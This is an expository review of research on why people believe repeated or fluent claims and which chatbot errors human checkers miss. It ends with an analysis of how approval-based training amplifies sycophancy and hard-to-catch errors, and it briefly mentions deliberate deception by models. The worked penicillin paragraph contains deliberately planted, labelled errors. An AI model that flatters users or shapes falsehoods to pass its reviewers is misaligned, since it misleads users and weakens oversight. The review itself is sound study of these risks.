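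Repetition can make a false claim seem truer even to people who know the correct answer, although psychologists long assumed that people rely on fluency only when they don't know it. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) showed people false statements that contradict common knowledge, such as one that called the Atlantic the largest ocean on Earth. People rated these statements as truer when they had seen them before, even when a separate check showed that they knew the correct fact. This is another example of knowledge neglect, but here people were judging whether the claim was true.

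Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how people judge whether a statement is true. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and rely on fluency only if the search fails. In the fluency-first model, people who find the statement easy to process, and don't discount that feeling, call it true without searching their memory. They search only if the feeling of ease is missing, and guess if they find nothing. The fluency-first model fitted people's answers better.

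Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, think this comparison was unfair to the knowledge-first model. Fazio and colleagues had given the model more unknown quantities than the data could determine. They had also assumed that people use their knowledge as easily to reject a false statement as to confirm a true one. Shechter and Klauer argue that rejecting is harder, because a false statement overlaps less with the fact in memory and is therefore a worse reminder of it. They revised the model to reflect this and reanalysed seven datasets, but neither model performed clearly better.

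They also doubt that the participants knew as much as Fazio and colleagues assumed. One method counted a falsehood as known if 60% of a separate group had answered correctly, even though many had not. The individual knowledge checks showed people the true and false versions together, which makes the fact easier to remember than reading the false version alone. The same problem could affect a review of AI output. A checker who picks "chemistry" over "medicine" when offered both may not have been able to recall "chemistry" while reading the biography.

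In one of their own experiments, Shechter and Klauer gave 126 German students a hint before each statement. Some hints were useful, such as "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not" before a statement about aeroplanes without engines, and others were irrelevant. The useful hints made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not reliably reduce the effect of repetition. Shechter and Klauer's modelling supports the view that knowledge comes first, so "knowledge does not protect" is too strong as a general rule. Knowledge helps a great deal in judging a claim, but it doesn't seem to cancel the advantage a familiar claim has over an unfamiliar one, except perhaps when the claim is absurd.

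Repetition makes claims seem truer even to people with firm opinions. PsyPost's *Repetition boosts belief in false climate claims even for climate science advocates* describes research led by Mary Jiang of the Australian National University, in which supporters of climate science found climate-sceptical claims truer after repetition.

The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* describes experiments in which people mistook claims they had recently read for things they had already known. A checker choosing which claims to look up will probably skip the ones they think they know.

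### Ambiguous claims and blatant falsehoods

In most experiments, repetition has the largest effect on claims that people are unsure about. *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022) describes an argument by Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) that this pattern may be misleading. Fazio and colleagues propose that repetition adds the same amount of belief to every claim, but that the gain is harder to see when a claim is very plausible or very implausible.

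The argument is that people differ in how true a given claim seems to them, and each person answers "true" if this impression is above some threshold. When a claim is ambiguous, many people are just below the threshold, so a small increase from repetition moves a lot of them above it. Hardly anyone is near the threshold for "The Earth is a perfect square". Repetition makes that claim seem slightly less ridiculous to everyone, but nearly all still answer "false".

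Fazio, Rand and Pennycook tested whether repetition works equally on all claims by asking about 500 people to judge 80 statements that ranged from absurd to obvious. If it does, repetition should raise belief most for claims that half of people call true, whereas if it works better on plausible claims, the peak should be at claims that more than half call true. They found the peak at 53%, with a margin of error from 49% to 59%. That is not reliably different from 50%, but repetition could still favour plausible claims somewhat.

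We can illustrate the argument with Ye and colleagues' average of 0.37 standard deviations. We assume that people's impressions of a claim follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that repetition moves the whole curve up by that amount without changing its width or the threshold. If 50% of people would accept an ambiguous claim when it is new, about 64% of those who have seen it before would accept it. For an implausible claim that 5% would accept when new, the figure rises to about 10%. Repetition adds fewer percentage points for the implausible claim, but it roughly doubles the share of people who accept it.

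If repetition makes true and false claims seem truer by the same amount, a checker becomes more lenient but no worse at telling them apart. If Ana, the checker in the earlier example, had seen every claim before, a shift of 0.37 standard deviations would cut her catch rate from 60% to about 45% and her false alarm rate from 10% to about 5%.

These shifts probably overstate the effect on a single claim. Experimenters usually calculate the standard deviation from each person's average rating over many statements, and these averages vary less than individual judgements. In Fazio, Rand and Pennycook's experiment, an effect of 0.41 measured this way meant only that people called 52% of repeated statements true, compared with 48% of new ones.

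Some evidence suggests that repetition does little to make blatant falsehoods seem true. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that it had no effect on extremely implausible statements. Lacassagne and colleagues suspected that the earlier study's measure was too coarse, so they showed such statements, including one that elephants run faster than cheetahs, five times and used a scale from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). Their 232 American participants rated the repeated statements −41.2 on average and the new ones −43.6. Repetition had a small effect, but the average rating was still close to "definitely false".

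Only 53% of the participants rated the repeated falsehoods higher on average than the new ones, while 28% rated them lower. Lacassagne and colleagues suggest that some people may take familiarity as a sign of falsehood when the claims are this silly. But each person judged only eight repeated and eight new statements, so chance alone would have produced some reversals. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that people differ. It reports two experiments with five sessions each and 108,600 judgements in total. Repetition affected some people substantially more than others, and these differences behaved like a stable trait. Some checkers are therefore probably more prone to the effect than others.

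Shechter and Klauer also tested implausible falsehoods, using true-or-false answers from 198 people. Repetition had a smaller effect on these (d = 0.17) than on plausible falsehoods (0.25) or true statements (0.37). The knowledge-first model fitted the data, and the fluency-first model did not. They take this as evidence that firm knowledge overrides fluency. But by Fazio, Rand and Pennycook's argument, the effect would be smaller at the bottom of the scale even if repetition added the same amount of belief to every claim.

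For a checker, the practical difference between the two accounts is small, because hardly anyone accepts a claim that the Earth is square, even when it is repeated. Errors that already seem fairly plausible are more worrying, and on either account repetition does the most to make these more believable.

### When it makes sense to trust familiarity

Using familiarity as a guide to truth is often reasonable, although the word "illusory" makes the effect sound like a flaw in human thinking. People generally try to say true things, and they are more likely to correct false claims than true ones. If true statements therefore get repeated more often than false ones, a familiar claim is more likely to be true than an unfamiliar one.

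For example, suppose half of the claims a person sees are true, and they see 30% of the true ones again but only 10% of the false ones. Out of 200 claims, 30 true ones and 10 false ones are repeated. A repeated claim is then true 75% of the time, so a person who can't check it is right to trust it more. The experiments remove this advantage because the experimenter chooses which statements to repeat regardless of whether they are true.

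People also seem able to learn not to treat fluency as a sign of truth. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect reversed after participants learned to associate fluency with falsehood. Lacassagne and colleagues mention another, in which repetition made people more likely to think that a statement had circulated as fake news. These findings suggest that people's trust in fluency depends partly on what they have learned from experience.

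People still rely partly on repetition when they have better evidence. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2018), an adviser told participants whether each statement was true. Repetition still affected their judgements, even when the experimenters described the adviser as 100% accurate. If the effect were purely a sensible response to limited information, it should have disappeared.

### Whether AI text removes the justification

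Smooth writing is a poor reason to believe a claim in AI text. Human authors who don't understand a subject sometimes write about it vaguely or clumsily, which hints to the reader that they may be wrong. To the extent that a language model's mistakes lack these signs, relying on ease of reading makes a checker's judgement less reliable.

Mikell and Powell point out that fluency is relative. A sentence feels easy compared with something else, and the sentences in a chatbot's answer are all about equally smooth. Good writing may therefore make the whole answer more believable than a clumsier source without making any one claim in it more believable than the rest. Ye and colleagues' average is for repetition, so it doesn't show how much good writing adds.

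Language models learn from human writing, so a claim in their output may be familiar because many people have made it, which is still some evidence that it is true. But models can also pick up popular misconceptions this way. Hassan and Barber cite a survey in which nearly half of the teachers in Britain and the Netherlands believed that people use only 10% of their brains. A checker who has heard this claim many times learns nothing new about whether it is true by reading it again in a chatbot's answer.

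Repetition within a chatbot's output deserves even less trust. If an answer says in its introduction, timeline and conclusion that Curie's second Nobel Prize was in medicine, the three mentions are no better evidence than one. Asking the same model again in a new conversation is a slightly better check, because a random error may not recur. But an error the model makes consistently will recur, and it will seem more familiar the second time.

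Users could in principle learn to ignore these feelings, as the participants in the reversal experiment did. But they would need regular feedback on which smooth and familiar claims were false, and someone who rarely checks a chatbot's answers won't get it.

### Repeated claims from AI systems

It is hard to find a direct test in which people read the same chatbot claim twice and then judge whether it is true. Several researchers have instead looked for the illusory truth effect in language models. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment that works for both people and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which allows a comparison. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) studies repetition in simulated social media with language models as the users. These experiments test whether repetition influences models, not whether it makes people believe what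 models tell them.

A closer comparison may be with people who don't care whether what they say is true. *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which readers were more likely to believe false statements from such a person than from a liar. Repetition made the indifferent speaker's statements seem much truer. If readers think a chatbot has no wish to deceive them, repetition might make its errors seem truer in a similar way. The analogy is limited, because the study was about human speakers and many people have heard that chatbots make things up.

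The evidence for pictures is more direct. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, showed people genuine photographs and AI-generated images. The participants then judged some of these images again, along with new ones, and found the repeated images more credible. This was as true of the AI-generated images as of the genuine ones. According to Tel Aviv University's own account of the study, *Seeing Is Believing?*, participants judged whether each image showed a real object or event.

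The effect was stronger among sceptical participants, those who generally gave the images lower ratings, so general scepticism did not protect people in this experiment. The university suggests that cautious people may rely more on repetition. Or people who already found most images credible may have had less room to raise their ratings, much as repetition has little visible effect on statements that everyone accepts.

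Repetition may also make the source of a claim seem more credible. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach, 2025) reports four experiments. In the first, 90 participants saw 40 individuals, each with one statement, and half of the statements were repeats. Participants found both the repeated statements and the people who made them more credible. In the second, 65 participants also found new statements more credible when they came from individuals whose earlier statements had been repeated.

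The third experiment, with 180 people, left out the initial rating of the statements' truth, and the effect on sources did not appear. It did appear in the fourth and largest experiment, with 435 people, whatever task the participants had done. So the effect is probably real, but its absence from one of the four experiments is a reason for some caution.

If this effect extends to chatbots, a model that tells people things they have already heard would seem more reliable when it tells them something new. A checker might read nine familiar facts about Marie Curie and then more readily accept a tenth that is wrong. However, the experiments compared many human speakers with each other, and a person who uses one chatbot every day has no such comparison.

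## Which AI errors checkers are likely to miss

The experiments on trivia suggest that checkers are likely to miss an AI error if it closely resembles the truth, if the sentence gives it little emphasis, or if they have seen the claim before. Researchers have tested only some of these predictions on people who check AI output.

### Six classes of error

Subtle errors seem to be common in what chatbots write. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 responses from real conversations. Twelve of them made factual claims, and 9 of those 12 contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book title attributed to a real author. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) reports that when another AI model evaluated 103 summaries, most of the errors it found were subtle inaccuracies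 or unsupported inferences, including wrong dates, events in the wrong order and misreported values.

The table below lists six classes of error. Its software examples come from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), an experiment in which a Google model planted errors in good chatbot answers while changing as little as possible. It tested whether feedback helps models repair such errors and did not measure how often people notice them. The examples about UNESCO and the Portuguese health service come from *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people evaluate chatbots. The one about editing tools comes from *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on how to study AI errors.

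| Error | Why it should pass | Example from AI output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closely related name, date, drug or legal case replaces the right one | It shares most features with the right one, so a partial match accepts it | Advice to load NumPy, a software library for calculations, when the task needs pandas, a library for tables | Trivia experiments. Studies of AI text have only compared small fabrications with gross ones |
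| A question or subordinate clause takes something false for granted | The reader concentrates on the answer or the main clause | A list of the changes in a UNESCO charter that does not exist | Trivia experiments, plus one case with AI output |
| A number, negation or scope changes but the gist survives | The topic and all the other words still fit | An instruction to install a program only if the user is not an administrator, when it should say the opposite | Extrapolation |
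| A real source does not support the claim | The source exists and is on the right topic | An article about health service managers, cited for a claim that a reform benefits patients | Extrapolation |
| The same error recurs in a document or across sessions | Familiar claims seem truer | An editing tool that introduces the same wrong term throughout a text | Experiments with trivia and headlines, but not with repeated chatbot claims |
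| Something essential is missing | There is no wrong word to notice | A command that should delete inactive accounts but deletes all accounts, because the condition is missing | Tested on AI output, with mixed results |

The prediction about numbers, negations and scope is the least certain, because the Moses experiments mostly swapped one name or noun for another. Changing eight to eighteen leaves nearly everything else in a sentence intact, so a reader who compares it only roughly with memory is likely to accept it. But losing a "not" can reverse the meaning, and the reader may notice that the new claim is absurd. In one error from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a statement that inflation had forced a central bank to raise interest rates became a statement that higher rates had forced inflation up. The reversed sentence contains the same concepts, so a hurried reader might well accept it, but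 an economist would probably object at once.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot writes this short history of penicillin for a clinic's newsletter, and a family doctor reads it once without looking anything up:

> Penicillin was the first drug to cure bacterial infections. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928 at St Thomas' Hospital in London. After Fleming had purified it, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain tested it in Oxford on eighteen infected mice. Half of the mice got the drug, and the other half died within a day. The Oxford team's 1940 paper in *The Lancet* reported the first cures in human patients. In 1945 all three men shared a Nobel Prize for the first drug to cure bacterial infections. Penicillin remains a standard treatment for bacterial throat infections, and patients can start taking it at once.

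The paragraph contains one error of each class. The ranking below, from most to least likely to get past a checker, is an untested prediction.

| Rank | Error | Correct fact | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eighteen mice | Eight mice | Few doctors know the number, and either one fits the story |
| 2 | The 1940 paper reported cures in patients | It reported animal experiments, and results in patients followed in 1941 | The journal and the paper are real, and the doctor would have to open the paper to find the error |
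| 3 | St Thomas' Hospital | St Mary's Hospital | Both are London teaching hospitals named after saints |
| 4 | Fleming had purified penicillin | The Oxford team purified it | The claim is in a subordinate clause and fits Fleming's fame, but some doctors know the Oxford story |
| 5 | Penicillin was the first drug to cure bacterial infections (stated twice) | Salvarsan, a syphilis drug, and the sulfa drugs came earlier | Repetition helps the claim, but doctors learn about the sulfa drugs, and the word "first" invites a challenge |
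| 6 | No warning about penicillin allergy | Allergic patients can have a fatal reaction | No word is wrong, but doctors ask about this allergy all the time |

The ranking depends heavily on what the checker knows. A historian of medicine would probably catch the claim about the *Lancet* paper. A patient might never think of allergies, so the missing allergy warning could move from the bottom of the list to near the top. It is also the only error here that could kill somebody, which is a good reason to have a doctor check the paragraph.

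### Small and gross fabrications

Two experiments have directly compared how well people detect small and gross fabrications in chatbot answers. The earlier one, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), tested 419 people in the United States on answers from GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. The researchers took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and had the model write three answers to each, one genuine, one with a small fabrication and one with a gross fabrication. For one question, the genuine answer was the colour white. The small fabrication changed it to a pale violet hue, and the gross one changed it to neon green and called it a closely guarded secret of space agencies.

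Each participant rated 18 answers, six of each kind, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, participants who saw no warning about possible errors caught 25% of the small fabrications and 48% of the gross ones. Nahar and colleagues describe these rates as near or below chance, but their chance level of 40% assumes that people pick one of the five ratings at random. A rating of 3, "unsure", counted as a miss, although an unsure reader might look the claim up.

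The second experiment, *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), used answers from three stronger models (GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1). Of its 560 participants, 191 judged the answers without search results. The table shows average ratings from people who had neither a warning nor search results.

| Answer | Accuracy, 2024 | Accuracy, 2025 | Confidence in own rating, 2025 |
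|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 3.98 | 3.91 |
| Small fabrication | 3.29 | 3.66 | 3.53 |
| Gross fabrication | 2.56 | 3.01 | 3.74 |

In both experiments, people found small fabrications more believable than gross ones. They also rated both kinds as more believable in 2025. This may be because stronger models write more convincing falsehoods, but the instructions for producing the fabrications had also changed, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

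People were least confident when they rated small fabrications, which resembles the faint doubt of people who fall for the Moses illusion. Motivation didn't help much with small fabrications. Participants who said they enjoyed thinking hard gave lower accuracy ratings than others did to gross fabrications but not to small ones, and they were more confident in all their ratings.

These results fit partial matching, but they are not a clean test of it, because the gross fabrications differed from the small ones in tone as well as in distance from the truth. Talk of secrets and revelations could make readers suspicious even if they do not know the right colour.

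In the 2024 experiment, participants could also click "like" or "dislike" under each answer, as ChatGPT users can. They liked 71% of the genuine answers and 52% of those with small fabrications. Developers can use such clicks to train models.

### Learners and engineering students

Catch rates can be much lower when people are using a chatbot rather than grading it. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Tiffany Li of the Stevens Institute of Technology and her colleagues built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 learners could use an online textbook and search engines. They could report a problem with a button under each response, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

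According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners using a chatbot that made errors had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Some may have noticed errors without reporting them. But these learners got only 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none, so many probably believed what they read.

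Some learners checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This is a sensible way for an expert to save time, but it fails for beginners, who know little that an error could contradict. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Learners who trusted it less reported more errors.

Engineering students did far better in a small study, *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026). Deutsch and Oca showed 38 students four physics problems with solutions from GPT-5.1, two correct and two wrong. The students accepted 7.9% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of the correct ones. They were good at telling correct solutions from wrong ones (sensitivity, d′, of about 2.2) and had a slight bias toward rejecting solutions (a slightly negative criterion).

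Several features of this study made the errors easier to catch. The students had to judge every solution, and they could work out the answers themselves. Half of the solutions were wrong, and people tend to catch more errors when errors are common. Because only two solutions were wrong, the catch rate also depends heavily on which problems Deutsch and Oca picked. Still, the study shows that people don't always accept confident AI errors. The students who used AI most often were the least accurate, but a correlation among 38 people is weak evidence about the cause.

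### Fabricated references

Invented references have got past expert reviewers at several scientific conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analyses 100 of them from 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, found the references by scanning 4,841 papers.

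Ansari classified 27 of the 100 references as mixtures of real and invented details. One gave the title of a real paper but left out two of its authors, added another researcher and named the wrong conference. The main problem with four others was an identifier that led to a real paper with a different title and authors. A reviewer who clicked the link and saw a paper could easily be reassured.

However, close resemblance can't explain all of these misses. Another 66 references were complete inventions, including one by "John Smith and Jane Doe", and a further reference listed its author as "Firstname Lastname". Ansari argues that reviewers missed the fabrications because their plausible details let them pass several quick checks at once. The "Firstname Lastname" example suggests a simpler explanation, that many reviewers don't read the reference list. The collection contains only references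 that reviewers missed, so it can't be used to calculate miss rates. Complete inventions may dominate it just because models produce so many of them.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, also found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference among those published at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined research on computing education and found 30 invented references in 14 papers. At the worst-affected conference, 2.3% of papers had at least one. Most of the suspicious references in that study were genuine but had ordinary mistakes or variant details, so a checker who rejected every mismatch would reject many genuine references.

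A fabricated reference can also spread from one paper to another. Ansari found one of the 100 in an early version of an unrelated paper and suspects that a model had learned it from that version. Someone who searched for the title might find the unrelated paper and take it as confirmation that the reference is real.

A real source that doesn't support the claim takes more work to detect, because the checker has to read it. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims from AI-written reports, with excerpts from the cited sources in front of them. They agreed with an AI evaluator 69% of the time about whether a claim had full support, and were stricter than the AI in 85% of the disagreements. This suggests that people can be quite demanding once they see the passage. The study doesn't give a catch rate, because it compared two sets of opinions. An ordinary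 reader would also have to open each source to find the passage.

### Code and mathematics

Deutsch and Oca cite a 2024 study by Kabir and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. More than half of its answers were incorrect, and participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases. They often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct human answers because the explanations were clear and sounded professional. Today's models make far fewer programming mistakes, so the share of wrong answers is out of date, but people may still prefer answers that are clear and sound professional.

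A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. A small change of scope can make it a different theorem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into formal language by hand and reviewed the results. AI audits then found mistakes that this review had missed in 11 of the translations. For another seven theorems, the audits found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

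People wrote these statements, but an AI translation could contain the same kind of error. FormalConjectures, a larger public collection, had 3,604 formal statements in October 2026 and had merged 511 fixes for mistranslations.

We can learn less about missed errors from reviews of proofs that are probably right. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. They found no surviving confirmed error of substance in any main result. Nobody had planted errors for the reviewers to find, so the audit can't show what share of errors they would have caught.

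### Omissions

When a text leaves out something essential, a reader can accept every sentence and still be misinformed. To notice the omission, the reader has to think of what should be there, which is a different task from checking the sentences on the page. We might therefore expect people to miss more omissions than wrong statements.

The evidence on which errors checkers miss is mixed. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on AI models' step-by-step explanations with various planted faults, and omissions were the hardest to detect. Readers may have filled in the missing steps themselves, as people do in ordinary arguments when speakers leave out what seems obvious.

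Doctors, however, were about equally bad at catching omissions and objective errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted both kinds of error in AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors. In another study, *CARE* (2026), clinicians compared AI summaries with the source medical text and, without assistance, found 50.4% of the important omissions. Having the source may have helped, since they could compare the two texts to find what was missing. But there were only three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper.

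AI reviewers may be worse than human ones at noticing omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions. If people don't share this weakness, a human checker could be particularly useful for finding what is missing.

### Length, formality and references

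The answer around a false claim can also make it harder to catch. Oliveira and colleagues had three evaluators judge answers from four chatbots in three rounds, with questions about recent events, then everyday problems, then things that do not exist. Two analysts judged the same answers separately and then reviewed the evaluators' scores and comments.

The evaluators tended to judge long, dense and formally structured answers better, even when the extra material was irrelevant. They often took the number of references as a sign of credibility without checking the quality of the sources. They sometimes called a clear and complete answer too brief. When the researchers asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Google's Gemini wrote 1,551 words and the French chatbot Le Chat wrote 386, but the longer answer was not correspondingly better.

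In the last round, one question was about what had changed in a new UNESCO charter on AI education, but no such charter exists. Le Chat wrote that the charter had been adopted in May 2025 and cited irrelevant documents. Gemini correctly wrote that it did not exist, but then listed changes to it. None of the three evaluators reported the problem with Gemini's answer, perhaps because the list looked like a helpful reply.

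Scoring answers on separate criteria did not solve the problem. The evaluators confused correctness with depth, and relevance with consistency. They also disagreed a good deal. When a chatbot planned a train journey without giving an actual timetable, one evaluator gave it the lowest score for relevance, another gave it a middling score, and the third gave it the highest.

This is thin evidence for a general habit, because all three evaluators belonged to the research team and nobody compared a long and a short version of the same answer. But other studies point the same way. Oliveira and colleagues cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that longer answers made users more confident even when they were less accurate. In a later study of learners, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), a less wordy chatbot made errors involving logical fallacies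 easier to detect but did not lead learners to consult other sources more often.

Many users treat bad writing as a sign of AI error. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of those who had encountered AI fabrications named poor content quality as the main sign. Looking for poor quality helps users catch garbled or contradictory answers, but not well-written falsehoods. Respondents could also describe only the fabrications they had noticed.

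### Ignorance and neglect

Few of these studies included a knowledge check, so we can't tell how many of the missed errors contradicted something the checker knew. Nahar and colleagues reasonably left one out of the 2024 experiment, because asking people whether they knew the answers would have made everyone more alert and the effect of the warning harder to measure.

Neglect and ignorance need different remedies, but they can produce the same catch rate. Here are two invented groups of checkers:

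| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that contradict something the checker knows | 90% | 40% |
| Catch rate for those errors | 25% | 50% |
| Catch rate for all other errors | 5% | 5% |
| Overall catch rate | 23% | 23% |
| Errors missed through neglect | 67.5% | 20% |
| Errors missed through ignorance | 9.5% | 57% |

If better reading habits eliminated all neglect, group A would catch about 90% of errors and group B only 43%. Li's statistics learners probably resemble group B. The doctors who checked messages to patients may be closer to group A, but this is a guess without a test of their knowledge.

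User reports also suggest that not knowing the subject is an important reason people miss errors. The computer engineering students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) most often noticed false AI answers about coding and other technical topics, which they knew well. In the fact-check of real conversations, one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it invented something. But people notice more errors in their own subject partly because they ask more questions about it.

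In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) test whether a model that answers a question wrongly knows the right answer. They ask the same question in different words and with different instructions and settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the Moses illusion, because the model had the knowledge and failed to use it. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation. The labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings. Rewording a question can therefore expose a semantic illusion but not a confabulation.

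Knowledge neglect explains little when the AI's output goes beyond what the checker knows, because the checker has no relevant knowledge to neglect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), researchers asked people about fine visual details in films and gave them AI advice that was almost always wrong. The advice made people less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when they were paid for accuracy. Most people can't recall such details, so they had little to judge the answer by except whether it seemed plausible.

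Judging by plausibility would also explain why people catch more gross fabrications than small ones. Someone who doesn't know the right colour can still doubt a story about neon green and secretive space agencies, but has no reason to doubt pale violet. As models' knowledge overtakes that of the people who check them, more errors will probably be ones those people have no reason to doubt. Judging by plausibility also leads people to reject true claims that don't fit their beliefs. In the fact-check of real conversations, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes a user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda.

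## How training for approval and deliberate deception affect which errors pass

Developers often train models on checkers' verdicts. If people approve some kinds of error more readily than others, this training should make those kinds a larger share of the errors that remain. This can happen without the model intending it or having any information about its checkers. Deliberate deception, in which a model chooses falsehoods that people would believe, is a separate problem, though it might favour much the same errors.

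### Selection by approval

Suppose a model makes obvious and plausible errors equally often, and checkers accept 20% of the obvious errors and 70% of the plausible ones. The developer then trains the next version only on the accepted outputs, and each kind of output becomes more or less common in proportion to its acceptance rate. Plausible errors are now 3.5 times as common as obvious ones. Each further round multiplies the ratio by 3.5 again, so after three rounds it is about 43 to 1.

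Whether the model improves overall depends on how often checkers accept its correct outputs. In the table below, 80% of outputs are correct at the start, and checkers accept 90% of the correct ones.

| | At the start | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 80% | 88.9% | 94.3% |
| Obvious errors | 10% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Plausible errors | 10% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Catch rate for all errors | 55% | 41% | 31% |

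The model has become more accurate, and fewer errors get through. After three rounds, about 4% of all outputs are errors that a checker would accept, down from 9% at the start. But the share of errors that checkers catch has also fallen, from 55% to 31%, although they are as careful as before. Anyone who still relied on the catch rate from the first version of the model would trust the review too much.

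Plausible errors can also become more common in absolute terms. If checkers accepted only 60% of correct outputs, perhaps because these had more caveats and were duller to read, plausible errors would grow from 10% of all outputs to 16.5% after three rounds.

### The general form of the argument

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, but the theorem covers any behaviour. They consider an idealised form of RLHF that finds the best trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the original model. It changes the probability of each answer as follows:

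new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. The example above is the special case where the reward is the logarithm of the acceptance rate and β is the number of rounds. A behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than the answers that don't. The change is small if the original model almost never shows the behaviour, because training has little to amplify.

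Training can amplify raters' mild preference for a flattering falsehood over a correction. The standard reward model converts the odds that raters prefer one answer to another into a difference in reward. If they prefer the falsehood 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Training with β = 1, where β sets how strongly training favors higher reward, then multiplies the ratio of falsehoods to corrections by 1.5. Training with β = 5 multiplies it by about 7.6.

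Strong training can make falsehoods more common even when they earn less reward on average than the truth. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are false. Raters prefer nine tenths of these false answers to a correct one in 60% of comparisons, and the other tenth in only 1%. That tenth pulls the average reward for false answers slightly below the reward for correct ones, so very weak training makes falsehoods slightly rarer. But with β = 1, the share of false answers rises from 50% to about 57%, because training nearly eliminates the ones raters recognise and makes the rest more common.

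### Where the argument could fail

The argument holds only if human error is systematic, because random lapses, such as those of a tired checker, don't favour one kind of error over another. It also requires checkers to keep making the same mistakes. If they learn to recognise plausible errors as these become more common, such errors will no longer pass more often than others. A model that learns more facts may also stop making errors, whether plausible or implausible.

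The argument fails most clearly when training rewards verified correctness instead of approval, because a plausible error then receives no more reward than an obvious one. Shapira and colleagues give unit tests for programs and proof checkers for mathematics as examples, and they attribute any reward for wrong answers in such a setting to a flaw in the verifier's design. But verification protects only against errors that the verifier checks for. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and checking the final answer to a sum doesn't reward an accurate explanation of it.

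Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. Applying this penalty requires a reliable detector for agreement with false beliefs, which they admit is hard to build. To penalize plausible errors in general, a developer would need a detector for the errors that human checkers miss.

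### Whether raters prefer agreeable or convincing answers

The effect of training for approval depends on what raters reward. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. Raters were somewhat more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and such a match was consistently among the best predictors of their choices. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

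The researchers also tested whether people could resist a well-written falsehood. For each of 266 common misconceptions, crowd workers who couldn't look anything up chose between a correction with an explanation and a convincing answer that agreed with the misconception. To make the false answers persuasive, the researchers had a model write 4,096 for each misconception and picked the one that scored best. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

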